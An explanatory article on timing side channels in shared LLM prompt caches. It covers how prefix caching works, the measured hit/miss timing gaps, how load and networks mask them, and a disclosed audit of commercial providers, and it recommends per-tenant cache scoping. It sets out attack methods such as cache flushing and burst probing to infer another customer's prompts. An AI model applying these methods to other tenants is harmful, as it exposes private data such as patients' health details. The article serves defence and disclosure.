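# Timing leaks between customers in shared prompt caches, and per-tenant cache scoping as the fix

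## How prompt caches work and who shares them

A prompt cache stores the work a large language model service has done on earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the service reuses the stored work and computes only the rest, so the reply starts sooner and costs less to produce. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi among the commercial services that do this, along with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines for running models. If a service's customers all share one cache, the speed of one customer's reply depends partly on what the others have sent.

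A clinic might run its assistant on a service whose customers share a prompt cache, and open every prompt with the same long preamble of instructions, followed by a line of the form "Patient: ... Condition: ...". A second customer might obtain the preamble, perhaps because the same vendor sells the assistant to other clinics, and send it from a separate account. If the reply begins unusually soon and the second customer has never sent this text before, somebody else must have sent it recently. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that for a shared opening of 2,119 tokens (words or fragments of words), the wait was 149.6 milliseconds without a stored copy and 32.8 milliseconds with one.

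The quick reply contains no text from the clinic, because the cache holds intermediate numbers and the model still writes a fresh answer to each request. (A semantic cache is different: it returns a finished reply to any later question of similar meaning.) The second customer learns only that some text matched, and how much that reveals depends on how distinctive the text is. A match on "You are a helpful assistant" identifies nobody, but a match on the clinic's preamble points to the clinic, or at least to users of its software. If the match extends through a patient's name and a condition, the second customer has learned something about a person's health.

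### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one by one. The customer can observe the end of prefill when the first token arrives, and the delay between sending the request and receiving that token is called the time to first token (TTFT). *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) attributes most of this delay to queueing and prefill. A prompt cache reduces the time spent on prefill.

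At every layer of the network the model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, as Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, explain them, the query stands for what the current position is looking for, the keys for how to find it elsewhere in the text, and the values for the information to fetch from there. The layer then mixes the values. In the notation of Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, who introduced vLLM, the output at position i is a weighted average:

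o_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i

The weight a_ij is exp(q_i · k_j / √d) divided by the sum of the same expression over positions 1 to i, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Because the sum stops at i, later tokens don't affect the weight. The model's other operations process each position separately. Therefore, a token's key and value at any layer depend only on that token and the tokens before it.

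Models built this way are called decoder-only, and virtually all chat models are of this type. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, contrast them with encoder-only models, in which every token also draws on the tokens after it. Changing the end of a prompt in an encoder-only model changes the numbers computed for every token, so an engine cannot reuse the work done on the opening. In a decoder-only model it can, and the model behaves exactly as if it had computed everything afresh.

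Wu, Zhang and colleagues give two examples in *I Know What You Asked*. The words "I" and "enjoy" each have the same keys and values in "I enjoy coding" as in "I enjoy debugging". In "How do you do?", the two occurrences of "do" have different keys and values because different words precede them. A prompt that differs from a stored one at the first token therefore can't reuse any of it, even if the rest matches. For example, "Help me translate this sentence into English" and "Translate this sentence into English" can't reuse anything from each other, and a customer who put one extra word before the clinic's preamble would get a reply at the ordinary, slower speed.

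The KV cache holds the keys and values of all the tokens so far. An engine keeps it while a request is running because each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, Kwon and colleagues calculate that the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token (2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes), or about 1.6 gigabytes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. Engines generally discarded the cache when the request ended. The SGLang engine, introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name, instead keeps the keys and values of both prompts and replies so that later requests can reuse them.

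Operators have good reason to cache prompts. Song and colleagues cite cost savings of up to 90% on long prompts with the caching feature of Anthropic's Claude. vLLM's design page, *Automatic Prefix Caching*, calls the technique "almost a free lunch" because it doesn't change the model's outputs.

### Finding a match

An engine needs a quick way to tell how much of a new prompt it already holds. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of a fixed size, 16 tokens by default, and computes a hash for every full block. A hash is a short fingerprint of its input; with a good hash function H, two different inputs practically never share one. The hashes form a chain:

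h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

Because each hash is computed partly from the one before it, h_j identifies all the text from the first token to the end of block j. The engine looks for h_0 among its stored hashes, then h_1, and so on, stopping at the first one it does not find.

Suppose each block holds four tokens and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token. The clinic has sent a very short version of its prompt, and the second customer tries the same prompt with a different surname.

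| Block | Clinic's prompt | Second customer's prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You assist the staff | You assist the staff | hit |
| 1 | of a clinic . | of a clinic . | hit |
| 2 | Patient : Maria Lopez | Patient : Maria Keller | miss |
| 3 | . Condition : asthma | . Condition : asthma | miss |

The engine reuses the cached keys and values for eight tokens and computes them for the other eight. Block 2 misses even though three of its four tokens match, because the hash covers the whole block. Block 3 also misses, although all four of its tokens match, because its hash includes h_2, which has changed. This miss is correct, since the keys and values for "asthma" after "Maria Keller" differ from those after "Maria Lopez". The same rule applies in the developers' example on the vLLM page, where a 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier request but hits only two four-token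 blocks.

SGLang stores cached prompts in a radix tree. Each branch holds a run of tokens with their keys and values, and prompts that begin the same way share a path from the root. The engine matches a new request against the tree, reuses the keys and values for the tokens that match, and prefills the rest. In the example, the tree has a single branch of 16 tokens after the clinic's prompt. The second customer's prompt matches the first 11, up to and including "Maria", so the engine reuses 11 tokens, compared with 8 in the block cache. It splits the branch after "Maria", keeping the 11 tokens as a shared stem with two branches of 5 tokens each, one beginning with "Lopez" and the other with "Keller".

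SGLang matches token by token in its original design, where a page, its unit of storage, holds one token. Operators can choose larger pages. One benchmark in LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) runs the model DeepSeek R1 with 64-token pages, so prompts match only in multiples of 64 tokens. Yan and Zhang treat the two designs as equivalent in operation. Both do leak, but single-token pages leak in finer steps, because each further correct token lengthens the match, while a guesser facing blocks of 16 tokens must get a whole block right before the match lengthens.

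Strict prefix matching has at least one experimental exception. *Context Language Models* (2026) presents a patch to SGLang that also reuses tokens beyond the matching prefix after a model has edited the earlier part of its context. The patch keeps the relocated entries in slots private to the session, so they never enter the tree that customers share.

Neither the chain of hashes nor the path through the tree records who sent the text. Addagada traces the root of the problem to the engine computing its cache keys from tokens alone, which lets any customer's request match any other customer's entry. To prevent this, an operator has to add something to the key, such as a salt value that gives each tenant different keys for identical text.

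### Eviction

Stored tensors quickly fill a graphics processor's memory, so the engine has to evict, or remove, old entries to make room. It usually removes the least recently used entry first. NVIDIA's documentation lists this rule as SGLang's default, though SGLang now also offers policies based on frequency of use or priority.

In the original SGLang design, the rule applies to the leaves of the tree. The engine can remove a node only after everything below it is gone, and it never removes an entry that a running request is using. Cached entries and running requests share the same pool of memory, so a busy period can empty the cache. vLLM uses a queue to remove blocks in much the same order. When a request finishes, the engine releases its blocks in reverse order, on the assumption that other requests are less likely to reuse the end of a prompt. A hit takes a block out of the queue, and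 the block later rejoins at the back, so it stays cached longer.

This slightly reduces the risk to the clinic. Each request renews the preamble, which may stay in the cache all day, but the lines about individual patients are at the ends of the tree and are evicted first. A hit on one of those lines is evidence that it was used recently, and someone can detect that use only by sending a matching prompt before the line is evicted.

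The second customer's guesses also change the cache, because they are stored like any other prompts. A repeated guess may hit the copy left by the first attempt, and a large number of guesses can push out the entry that the customer is looking for. Song and colleagues count both effects among the practical obstacles to an attack. Large services add another obstacle because they run many servers, each possibly with a separate cache. Gu and colleagues make no assumption about which server receives a request. A service may choose one at random or pick one that already holds the prompt. SGLang's router does the latter to save computation, which would also tend to send a guess to the server holding the entry it matches.

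### User, organisation and global sharing

The second customer can hit the clinic's entries only if both are in the same cache scope, the group of users whose requests may match one another's entries. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels. With per-user caching, a request can match only what the same user has sent, and they see no potential for leakage. With per-organisation caching, a request can also match those of colleagues under the same billing account. They call this risk slight. An employee might learn something about the chief executive's prompts, but the organisation decides who its members are. With global sharing, a request can match anyone's prompt, and the quick reply in the clinic example requires this level.

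These levels describe accounts as the model provider sees them, which may not match the people whose data should stay apart. Song and colleagues consider an application, such as a document-analysis service, that sends all its users' requests to a model provider under the developer's single API key, the credential that identifies a customer, so the provider sees those users as one customer. If the vendor of the clinic's assistant connected a hundred clinics this way, they would all share one cache even if the provider used strict per-user caching. The word "tenant" is useful here because it means a customer whose data should be kept from the other customers of the same service, whether that is a person, a team or an organisation, and however the accounts are structured.

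### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this literature is an ordinary paying customer who can send any prompt and time the reply. The attacker has no access to the server, so they cannot read its memory, observe other customers' delays or send requests in their name. The victim uses the service normally and does not cooperate with the attacker.

An attacker needs no special equipment to time the reply. Gu and colleagues limit the reply to a single token, which most if not all commercial APIs allow, so the total response time is the time to first token. In more than half of the services they tested, the response also included the server's own timing, often in undocumented header fields, which removes network noise. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which providers publish because they bill by the token. In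 Song and colleagues' attack, the attacker first studies what cache hits and misses look like on the target service. Yan and Zhang, who are designing a defence against a strong attacker, also let the attacker use several accounts and send floods of filler requests to force evictions.

Assumptions about how much of the victim's text the attacker knows vary more and matter more. Matching starts at the first token, so a guess about a patient can't match unless everything before it is also right. In the clinic example, the attacker knows the preamble and the layout of the line that follows, and lacks only the name and the condition. The task is even easier for an attacker inside a shared application, because the application puts the preamble before whatever its users type. An outsider who doesn't know how the prompt begins has to search far more possibilities.

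### Earlier cache-timing attacks

Browser and processor caches leaked in the same way long before prompt caches did. In 2000 Princeton University announced that Edward Felten and Michael Schneider had found that a website could discover which other pages a visitor had recently viewed by timing certain browser operations, which go faster when a page is in the browser's cache. Bihlmeyer (2000), in *Re: cache cookies?*, a mailing-list post about the result, put the error rate below 10% in common settings. Attacks on processor caches followed in 2005. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, recovered a complete key for AES, a standard encryption method, from an encrypted Linux disk after 800 writes and 65 milliseconds of measurement. Daniel Bernstein independently described attacks on the same cipher. In a later version of the work, *Efficient Cache Attacks on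 AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Hu on deliberate covert signalling. They explain that the system protects the data in the cache but does not fully protect the information about which data a program has used, which closely describes the problem with prompt caches too. Browser makers eventually addressed the problem by narrowing the scope of the cache. From version 86, in late 2020, Chrome began to include the site that the user is visiting in the key of each stored file, so that a page on one site no longer hits files that another site loaded. This raised the overall rate of cache misses by about 3.6%.

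## How much faster a cache hit is, and when the difference can be seen

A cache hit saves the time the engine would have spent computing the matched tokens, so the gap between a hit and a miss is roughly proportional to the length of the match. On a data-centre processor, the gap is a few hundredths of a millisecond for a single token and can exceed a tenth of a second for a preamble of two thousand tokens. Whether another customer can see the gap depends on how much reply times otherwise vary, and they vary far less on a quiet local server than on a busy one across the internet.

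### The saving per token

Song and colleagues estimate the gap for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor made by NVIDIA. The model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and the A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second:

time to compute one token = (2 × 7 billion) / (312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.045 ms

If the token is already in the cache, the processor only has to read its keys and values from memory. The model has 32 layers, each key or value has 4,096 numbers of two bytes, and the memory delivers 1.5 terabytes per second:

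time to load one token = (2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes) / (1.5 terabytes per second) ≈ 0.35 microseconds

Loading cached keys and values is more than a hundred times faster than computing them, so a hit saves almost all of the computing time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Song and colleagues put computing at 0.45 milliseconds and loading at 0.22 microseconds. Computing takes ten times as long as it does for a model with a tenth as many parameters. Loading is slightly quicker than for the smaller model because the larger model's attention heads share keys and values in groups, so there is less to store for each token.

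The estimate assumes that the processor runs at its peak rate, and long prompts come fairly close to that. Addagada ran Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on an A100. A 2,119-token prompt would take about 103 milliseconds at the peak rate, but the cache miss took 149.6 milliseconds, so the processor reached 69% of its peak. A hit saved 116.8 milliseconds, or 0.055 milliseconds per token, slightly more than the estimate.

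*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports similar measurements on the H100, the A100's successor, using a model of the same size. It gives medians for requests sent one at a time.

| Processor and model | Shared tokens | Miss (ms) | Hit (ms) | Saved per token (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,119 | 149.6 | 32.8 | 0.055 | Addagada |
| A100, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,447 | 104.1 | 38.7 | 0.045 | Addagada |
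| H100, Qwen2-7B | 2,048 | 92.1 | 37.2 | 0.027 | Shewale and colleagues |
| H100, Qwen2-7B | 8,192 | 345.1 | 53.0 | 0.036 | Shewale and colleagues |
| Apple M4 laptop, Qwen2.5-3B | 781 | 1,861 | 173 | 2.16 | Addagada |

A hit still takes tens of milliseconds because the engine has to process the unmatched end of the prompt and produce a token. On the H100, a request with no shared opening took 25 milliseconds. Differences of a few milliseconds between rows probably mean little. On the A100, for example, the hit on the shorter prefix was slower than the hit on the longer one, which the theory doesn't predict.

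The laptop ran llama.cpp, which shares no code with vLLM, so the gap is not specific to vLLM's design. A cache hit saved about forty times as much time per token on the laptop as on the A100 because the laptop computes much more slowly.

### How many samples an attacker needs

Suppose someone times n requests that may be hits and n that are certainly misses, and compares the two averages. If single timings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages varies with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To report a false hit only 5% of the time, the attacker has to set the threshold 1.645 of these standard deviations above zero. To overlook a real hit only 5% of the time, the true gap Δ has to lie another 1.645 above the threshold. This gives Δ = 3.29 × σ√(2/n), or

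n ≈ 21.6 × (σ/Δ)²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. The next table uses an assumed noise of 5 milliseconds. The first three rows use the estimate of 0.045 milliseconds per token, and the last row uses Addagada's measurement.

| Length of match | Gap (ms) | Samples needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.045 | about 267,000 |
| 16 tokens, one vLLM block | 0.72 | about 1,040 |
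| 100 tokens | 4.5 | 27 |
| 2,119 tokens | 116.8 | 1 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because they are calculated for independent samples with noise that follows a bell curve, whereas on a real server one slow moment affects several neighbouring requests. Still, a cache hit becomes much easier to detect as the match gets longer. With this much noise, one sample per group is enough once the match is longer than about 520 tokens.

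For the clinic, this makes the preamble much easier to detect than a patient. The preamble is usually in the cache, so a correct guess about a patient saves only the time needed to process the line with the name and condition. If that line fills one block of 16 tokens, the attacker has to detect a gap of 0.72 milliseconds, even though the whole match may be two thousand tokens long.

A small timing gap can be detected when there is little noise. Song and colleagues ran SGLang on their own server and timed 15-token prompts that differed only in the last token. Over 4,000 runs, the times for hits and misses formed clearly different distributions. With the 70-billion-parameter model, they correctly identified 88% of hits from a single timing and mistook 10% of misses for hits. When they took ten timings and required more than five to look like hits, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

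This is far fewer than 267,000 samples, but the conditions were much better for the attacker. The larger model's gap is about ten times as wide. If the noise follows a bell curve, the single-timing error rates also imply a standard deviation of only about 0.4 times the gap, or roughly 0.2 milliseconds.

Reply times also rose and fell with the processor's power supply and other system noise, so Song and colleagues timed a known miss at almost the same moment as each guess and used the difference between the two. The known miss was the same prompt with a rare token at the end. The timing gap for one token stayed about the same for prompts of 1 to 200 tokens, so a single threshold worked for all of them.

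### Prompt length, model size and hardware

Pennas and colleagues compared reply times for cache hits and misses on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They report how much the two distributions overlap, from 0% (completely separate) to 100% (identical). At one request per second, the overlap fell as the shared prefix grew longer, and it fell at shorter lengths for the larger models. Below about 100 tokens, the distributions overlapped heavily. The smallest model showed almost no gap at any length tested, because it recomputes a missing prefix so quickly.

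Faster processors narrow the time gap between hits and misses. When Pennas and colleagues moved the same 7-billion-parameter model from an A100 to an H100, misses became much faster, which made them harder to tell from hits. In the table above, the H100 saved about half as much time as the A100 on a prefix of two thousand tokens. But longer prompts can more than offset this. With 8,192 shared tokens, the H100 saved 292 milliseconds, two and a half times what the A100 saved with 2,119.

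Operators also tend to cache only the prompts whose cache hits are easiest to detect by timing. Pennas and colleagues mention that OpenAI caches only prompts of more than 1,024 tokens. A minimum length excludes short matches, which are hard to detect anyway, and keeps the long ones.

The effect of model size is less certain outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues audited commercial services and found no clear relation between model size and signal strength, perhaps because providers run larger models on more hardware. Large models also leave less memory for the cache. On one H100 with 94 gigabytes, Shewale and colleagues found room for the keys and values of at least 1.25 million tokens beside a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 79,280 beside a 32-billion-parameter one. When requests drew on 128 prefixes of 8,192 tokens each, the larger model's hit rate on vLLM fell to 5.6%, although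 a cache that never evicted anything would have reached 66.7%. A larger model makes each hit easier to recognise, but its smaller cache may evict the victim's entry before anyone probes for it.

### Load

On a busy server, a request may spend more time waiting than a cache hit would save. When Pennas and colleagues raised the request rate on a 13-billion-parameter model, using prefixes of up to 500 tokens, the gap between hit and miss times closed. At high rates, the two distributions became nearly indistinguishable for every model they tested, on both types of processor.

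Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the loss on a live vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model while it served real users. The study expresses the signal as Cohen's d, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the timings (Δ/σ), so the formula above becomes n ≈ 21.6/d².

With no added load, d averaged 0.78, which corresponds to about 36 samples per group. When Abu Bakar added two background workers, programs that keep sending requests, d fell to 0.21, or about 487 samples per group. The average was 0.14 with four workers and 0.08 with eight, but with 12 runs at each level, these further drops could be due to chance. The 0.78 average comes from a server already in use, so an idle one might show a stronger signal.

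Four workers also reduced d on a vLLM server spread over two machines, from 3.42 to 0.51. By the same formula, the attacker would need 83 samples instead of 2. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive. They shared hardware with the production workload, so the machine was busy even in the trials without added load.

The signal was weaker under medium load than under full load. In a larger experiment of 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of the probing time overlapped with background requests, and calculated the chance that a random miss takes longer than a random hit (50% would be pure guessing). This chance was 65% without added requests, 53% when added requests overlapped with 61% of the probing time, and 57% when they overlapped with nearly all of it. The results ranked the same way when Abu Bakar alternated between low, medium and full load to reduce the influence of the time of day.

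Among the study's measures of load, fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests was the most closely related to a weak signal. A plausible explanation is that a steady queue delays hits and misses alike, while an intermittent one delays only some requests. The study did not observe the engine's scheduler, so this is a hypothesis.

Shewale and colleagues saw a similar contrast between steady and uneven traffic. When requests arrived at regular intervals, up to 16 per second, vLLM's median time to first token stayed at 19 milliseconds or less, and the 95th percentile was at most about 3 milliseconds higher. In a separate test with bursts of requests, the median rose from 42 milliseconds with one request in progress to 759 with 32. The request rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard cache hits are to detect. Real traffic is less regular than in the steady test and usually less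 extreme than in the burst test.

Load also hides much less from an attacker who measures more than the probe's own delay. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that a hit also speeds up the requests queued behind it, because the engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step and never sits idle while requests are waiting. On an idle vLLM server with an L40S processor, a hit on 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

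In one attack, the attacker surrounds the probe with short requests, sends them all in a single burst and counts the steps in which they finish. The count depends on how much work the burst contains and hardly at all on how long it waited, so ordinary queueing delay does not make the measurement unreliable.

Sun and Xiao replayed recorded production traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single probe with its surrounding requests was at least 98 percentage points more likely to indicate "cached" when the text was in the cache than when it was not (an advantage of at least 0.98). Each probe requires a burst of 20 to 176 requests, depending on the length of the text, and can fail if another customer's request arrives during the burst. On the L40S, the burst goes undisturbed at least 80% of the time only if other customers send fewer than about ten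 requests per second.

Operators therefore can't count on a busy server to protect their customers. Abu Bakar draws the same conclusion for the weaker, conventional signal, because an attacker can wait until traffic falls.

### Timing across the internet

An outside customer's timings also include network delay and the time the provider spends on other work before it sends the first token. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) timed three commercial services from a virtual machine in Virginia. The prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and in the hit condition the first 3,891 matched an earlier prompt from the same account. Fahey alternated hits and misses so that changes in the network would affect both, and collected 250 pairs for each test.

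On Fireworks, hits took 403 milliseconds on average and misses 445. The 42-millisecond gap was statistically clear, but it is only about a quarter of the A100 estimate for 3,891 tokens. Faster hardware could explain the shortfall, as could requests that were meant to hit the cache but reached a different server. On OpenAI's service, hits averaged 784 milliseconds and misses 825, a gap of about the same size, but the times varied too much for the test to detect it. On Groq, supposed hits were slower than misses, taking 766 milliseconds compared with 460.

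OpenAI and Groq both report in the reply how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, and these counts confirmed that the hits were real. The timings alone would have suggested that OpenAI had no cache and that something odd was happening at Groq. A failed timing test therefore doesn't prove that a service has no cache, or that customers don't share one, because the network, the routing or the queue may have hidden the difference in speed.

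### Probes that change what they measure

The sample sizes above assume that an attacker can repeat a measurement, but a repeated guess may hit the cached copy left by the first attempt. An attacker who averages ten attempts may be averaging one miss and nine hits on their own text, and so wrongly conclude that the clinic has treated this patient. *HijackKV* (2026) calls this "self-pollution".

Researchers who control both accounts can avoid the problem by using a new text for each measurement, as Gu and colleagues do in their audit by generating random prompts. An attacker who wants to know about a particular patient can't change the text, so they have to clear the cache between attempts.

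In the experiments by Song and colleagues, 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each were enough to push out the old entries. This took about five seconds and worked in all 10,000 tests. A large cache needs far more filler. Emptying the cache on the H100 that had room for at least 1.25 million tokens would take a similar number of filler tokens, and on a busy service other customers would be refilling it at the same time.

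Clearing the cache also removes the victim's entry, so the attacker gets roughly one clean reading each time the victim sends the text. The clinic sends its preamble all day, which gives the attacker many chances, but it may send the line about a particular patient only a few times. In that case, a signal that needs 36 samples, let alone 487, is of little use. An attack on rare text therefore depends mostly on whether a single reading is enough, which is more likely with long matches, quiet servers and methods like Sun and Xiao's.

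Researchers testing for a leak can also overlook it by reusing a prompt when they measure cache misses. Each measurement needs a "cold" prompt, one whose text is not in the cache. If they send the same prompt fifty times, only the first request is a miss. The average response time is then close to that of a hit, and they may conclude that the cache makes no difference.

Addagada guards against this by giving each cold request a unique opening and then checking the server's records. vLLM counts the tokens it looks up in the cache and the tokens it finds there. Dividing the increase in tokens found during the cold requests by the increase in tokens looked up gives the share that came from the cache. Addagada accepts a run only if this share is below 5%, and it was 0.7%.

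Another check uses the A100's peak speed. The processor needs at least 103 milliseconds to compute 2,119 tokens with this model, so a "cold" reply after 60 milliseconds must have come partly from the cache. Addagada also required two separate blocks of measurements to agree, and they differed by 1.14%. The reply times came from the server's counters, which excluded network delays. An outside customer can't read those counters and has to rely on the cached-token count in the reply, if the service provides one.

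## Testing a commercial API for cache sharing between customers

Anyone with two accounts at a provider can test whether its customers share a cache. One account plays the victim and sends a text, then the other plays the attacker and sends the same text. If the attacker's replies arrive sooner than they do for new text, the two accounts share a cache. Gu and colleagues at Stanford University ran a statistical version of this test on 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. At seven of those, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model.

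### The Stanford procedure

Gu, Li and colleagues describe collecting two sets of reply times in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the same study. To time a miss, they sent a new prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, such as "m x N j R". Common tokenizers turn each of these letters into one token, so the researchers knew the prompt's exact length. Such a prompt also has practically no chance of matching a real customer's text, because random letters can fill even one block of 16 tokens in about 3 × 10^27 ways.

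To time a cache hit, the researchers had the victim account send another random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times in a row. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens followed by 250 new ones, and the researchers timed the reply. The first new token always differed from the one it replaced, so the matching prefix was exactly 95% of the prompt. Only reusing work on that prefix could make the reply faster, because a service that just saved its replies to identical prompts would have no saved reply for this one.

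The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order and with new letters every time. They did this at up to four levels:

| Level | Victim and attacker | Attacker's prompt | Victim requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | same user | identical | 25 |
| Same opening | same user | new ending | 1, 5 or 25 |
| Within an organisation | two users, one organisation | new ending | 1, 5 or 25 |
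| Across organisations | two users, two organisations | new ending | 1, 5 or 25 |

The researchers tested a model at the next level only if they had detected caching at the previous one. They skipped the third level if the provider had no organisations or they had no access to that feature. At the last three levels, they started with one victim request and tried more only if they detected no caching.

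A test with 25 victim requests per timing used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the prices of the chat models tested. With one victim request per timing, the test takes 3.75 million tokens and costs less than a dollar. The clinic could easily afford to test its own provider.

### Why false alarms are rare

The two sets of timings overlap, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when they really differ. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how quickly replies accumulate. For any time t, let F_hit(t) be the share of the supposed hits that took no longer than t, and F_miss(t) the same share for the misses. The test looks for the moment at which the hits are furthest ahead:

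D = the largest value of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) over all t

This is the one-sided version of the test, which ignores moments when the misses are ahead.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the service keeps nothing about a prompt that affects the timing of later ones. If that is true, the attacker's prompt in the hit procedure is just another string of random letters that the service has to process from scratch, and both procedures draw their timings from the same distribution. Sorted from fastest to slowest, the 500 timings then resemble a shuffled deck with 250 red and 250 black cards. Every order is equally likely, however noisy the network is and whatever shape the noise has. The chance that red gets at least k cards ahead of black somewhere in the deck follows from counting alone:

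P(D ≥ k/250) = C(500, 250 + k) / C(500, 250)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For k = 68, the chance is 7.6 in a billion.

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if this probability, the p-value, was below 10^-8 (one in a hundred million). They divided this threshold by three because they might test the same service with 1, 5 and 25 victim requests, and halved it again where they used both their own clock and the server's. By the formula above, the hits had to be ahead by 27 or 28 percentage points at some moment. Across all 22 models and all four levels, the chance of any false alarm is below one in a million.

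The guarantee covers only the finding that the timings differ. Caching is the obvious explanation, but the victim's requests come just before the attacker's and might speed up the next reply in another way, such as by waking an idle server. This is unlikely, because the difference faded away when the researchers shortened the matching part of a 1,000-token prompt, even though the victim sent as much text as before.

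A negative result is much less reliable. Suppose a service has S servers with separate caches and sends each request to one of them at random. After one victim request, only one in S of the attacker's requests can be a hit, so the share of fast responses can't be much more than 1/S higher than it is among misses. With four or more servers, the test would usually miss the cache even if every hit were obvious. After 25 victim requests, the share of the attacker's requests that can be hits rises to 1 − (1 − 1/S)^25, which stays above 28% for up to 76 servers. This may be why some services showed sharing only after 25 requests.

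### Results from September and October 2024

Gu and colleagues detected caching in nine of the 22 models. The table gives the widest level of sharing they found for each model and the smallest number of victim requests that revealed it.

| Provider and model | Who shared the cache | Victim requests | Average precision, own clock | Average precision, server's clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | all customers | 25 | 0.80 | – |
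| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | all customers | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 5 | 0.84 | – |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | all customers | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | all customers | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | one organisation | 1 | 0.84 | – |
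| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | one organisation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Average precision measures how well a single timing separates hits from misses, which matters more to an attacker than the p-value. Suppose an attacker ranks all 500 timings from fastest to slowest and labels every timing faster than some cutoff a hit. Precision is the share of those timings that came from the hit procedure, and average precision combines precision across all cutoffs. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. Average precision was near 0.8 for most models.

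An attacker could do better than 0.8 suggests by counting only very fast replies as hits. The researchers found that this gave nearly perfect precision but overlooked many hits. Some of those were probably cache misses, because the request went to a server that did not hold the text. But half the timings in the experiment came from the hit procedure, so an attacker whose guesses are mostly wrong would see more false alarms for every real hit.

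Using the server's own clock raised the score only from 0.79 to 0.86 for GPT-4o mini and made almost no difference for Fireworks, OpenAI's embedding service or Lepton.

The scope of the cache depended on the model as well as the provider. OpenAI shared a cache between organisations for text-embedding-3-small, but not for its chat model, GPT-4o mini. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which applications use to search documents by meaning. Microsoft's Azure also shared the embedding model's cache between customers, while the test detected no caching there for GPT-4o mini. If the clinic had checked only the chat model behind its assistant, it would have missed a possible leak from the patient records it indexed for search.

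The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini exactly matched the two companies' documentation, which said that members of an organisation shared a cache but different organisations did not. The researchers took this to confirm that their method worked, and did not count documented sharing within an organisation as a vulnerability.

The test can miss caching, as it did with DeepSeek, one of the 13 models for which it found none. DeepSeek's replies included a count of cached tokens, which confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but the difference in timing between hits and misses was not statistically significant. DeepSeek said that users did not share its cache, and further tests supported this. For the other 12 models, the researchers stopped after the first level, so they never tested whether customers shared a cache that the timings had failed to reveal, and the count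 of seven providers out of 17 that shared caches between customers is therefore a minimum.

### The effect of shorter prompts and matches

Gu and colleagues then varied the prompt length from 5 to 5,000 tokens at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, the three providers where one victim request had been enough to show sharing between customers. Average precision was fairly high and stable above roughly 1,000 tokens, but it fell as prompts got shorter and was no better than chance for the shortest. The same happened when they kept the prompt at 1,000 tokens and shortened the matching prefix by replacing more of the ending.

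A match on the clinic's long preamble would be easy to detect. The researchers didn't directly measure the much smaller difference a patient's line would make, but they reported that they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, which was one reason their attempt to extract unknown prompts failed. The audit is good evidence that outsiders could confirm long texts on commercial services in 2024, but much weaker evidence that they could discover short secrets.

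### Disclosure and what providers changed

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about their results in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. They report that at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding service before the paper came out. The table therefore describes the services in autumn 2024, and some of its results were out of date by publication.

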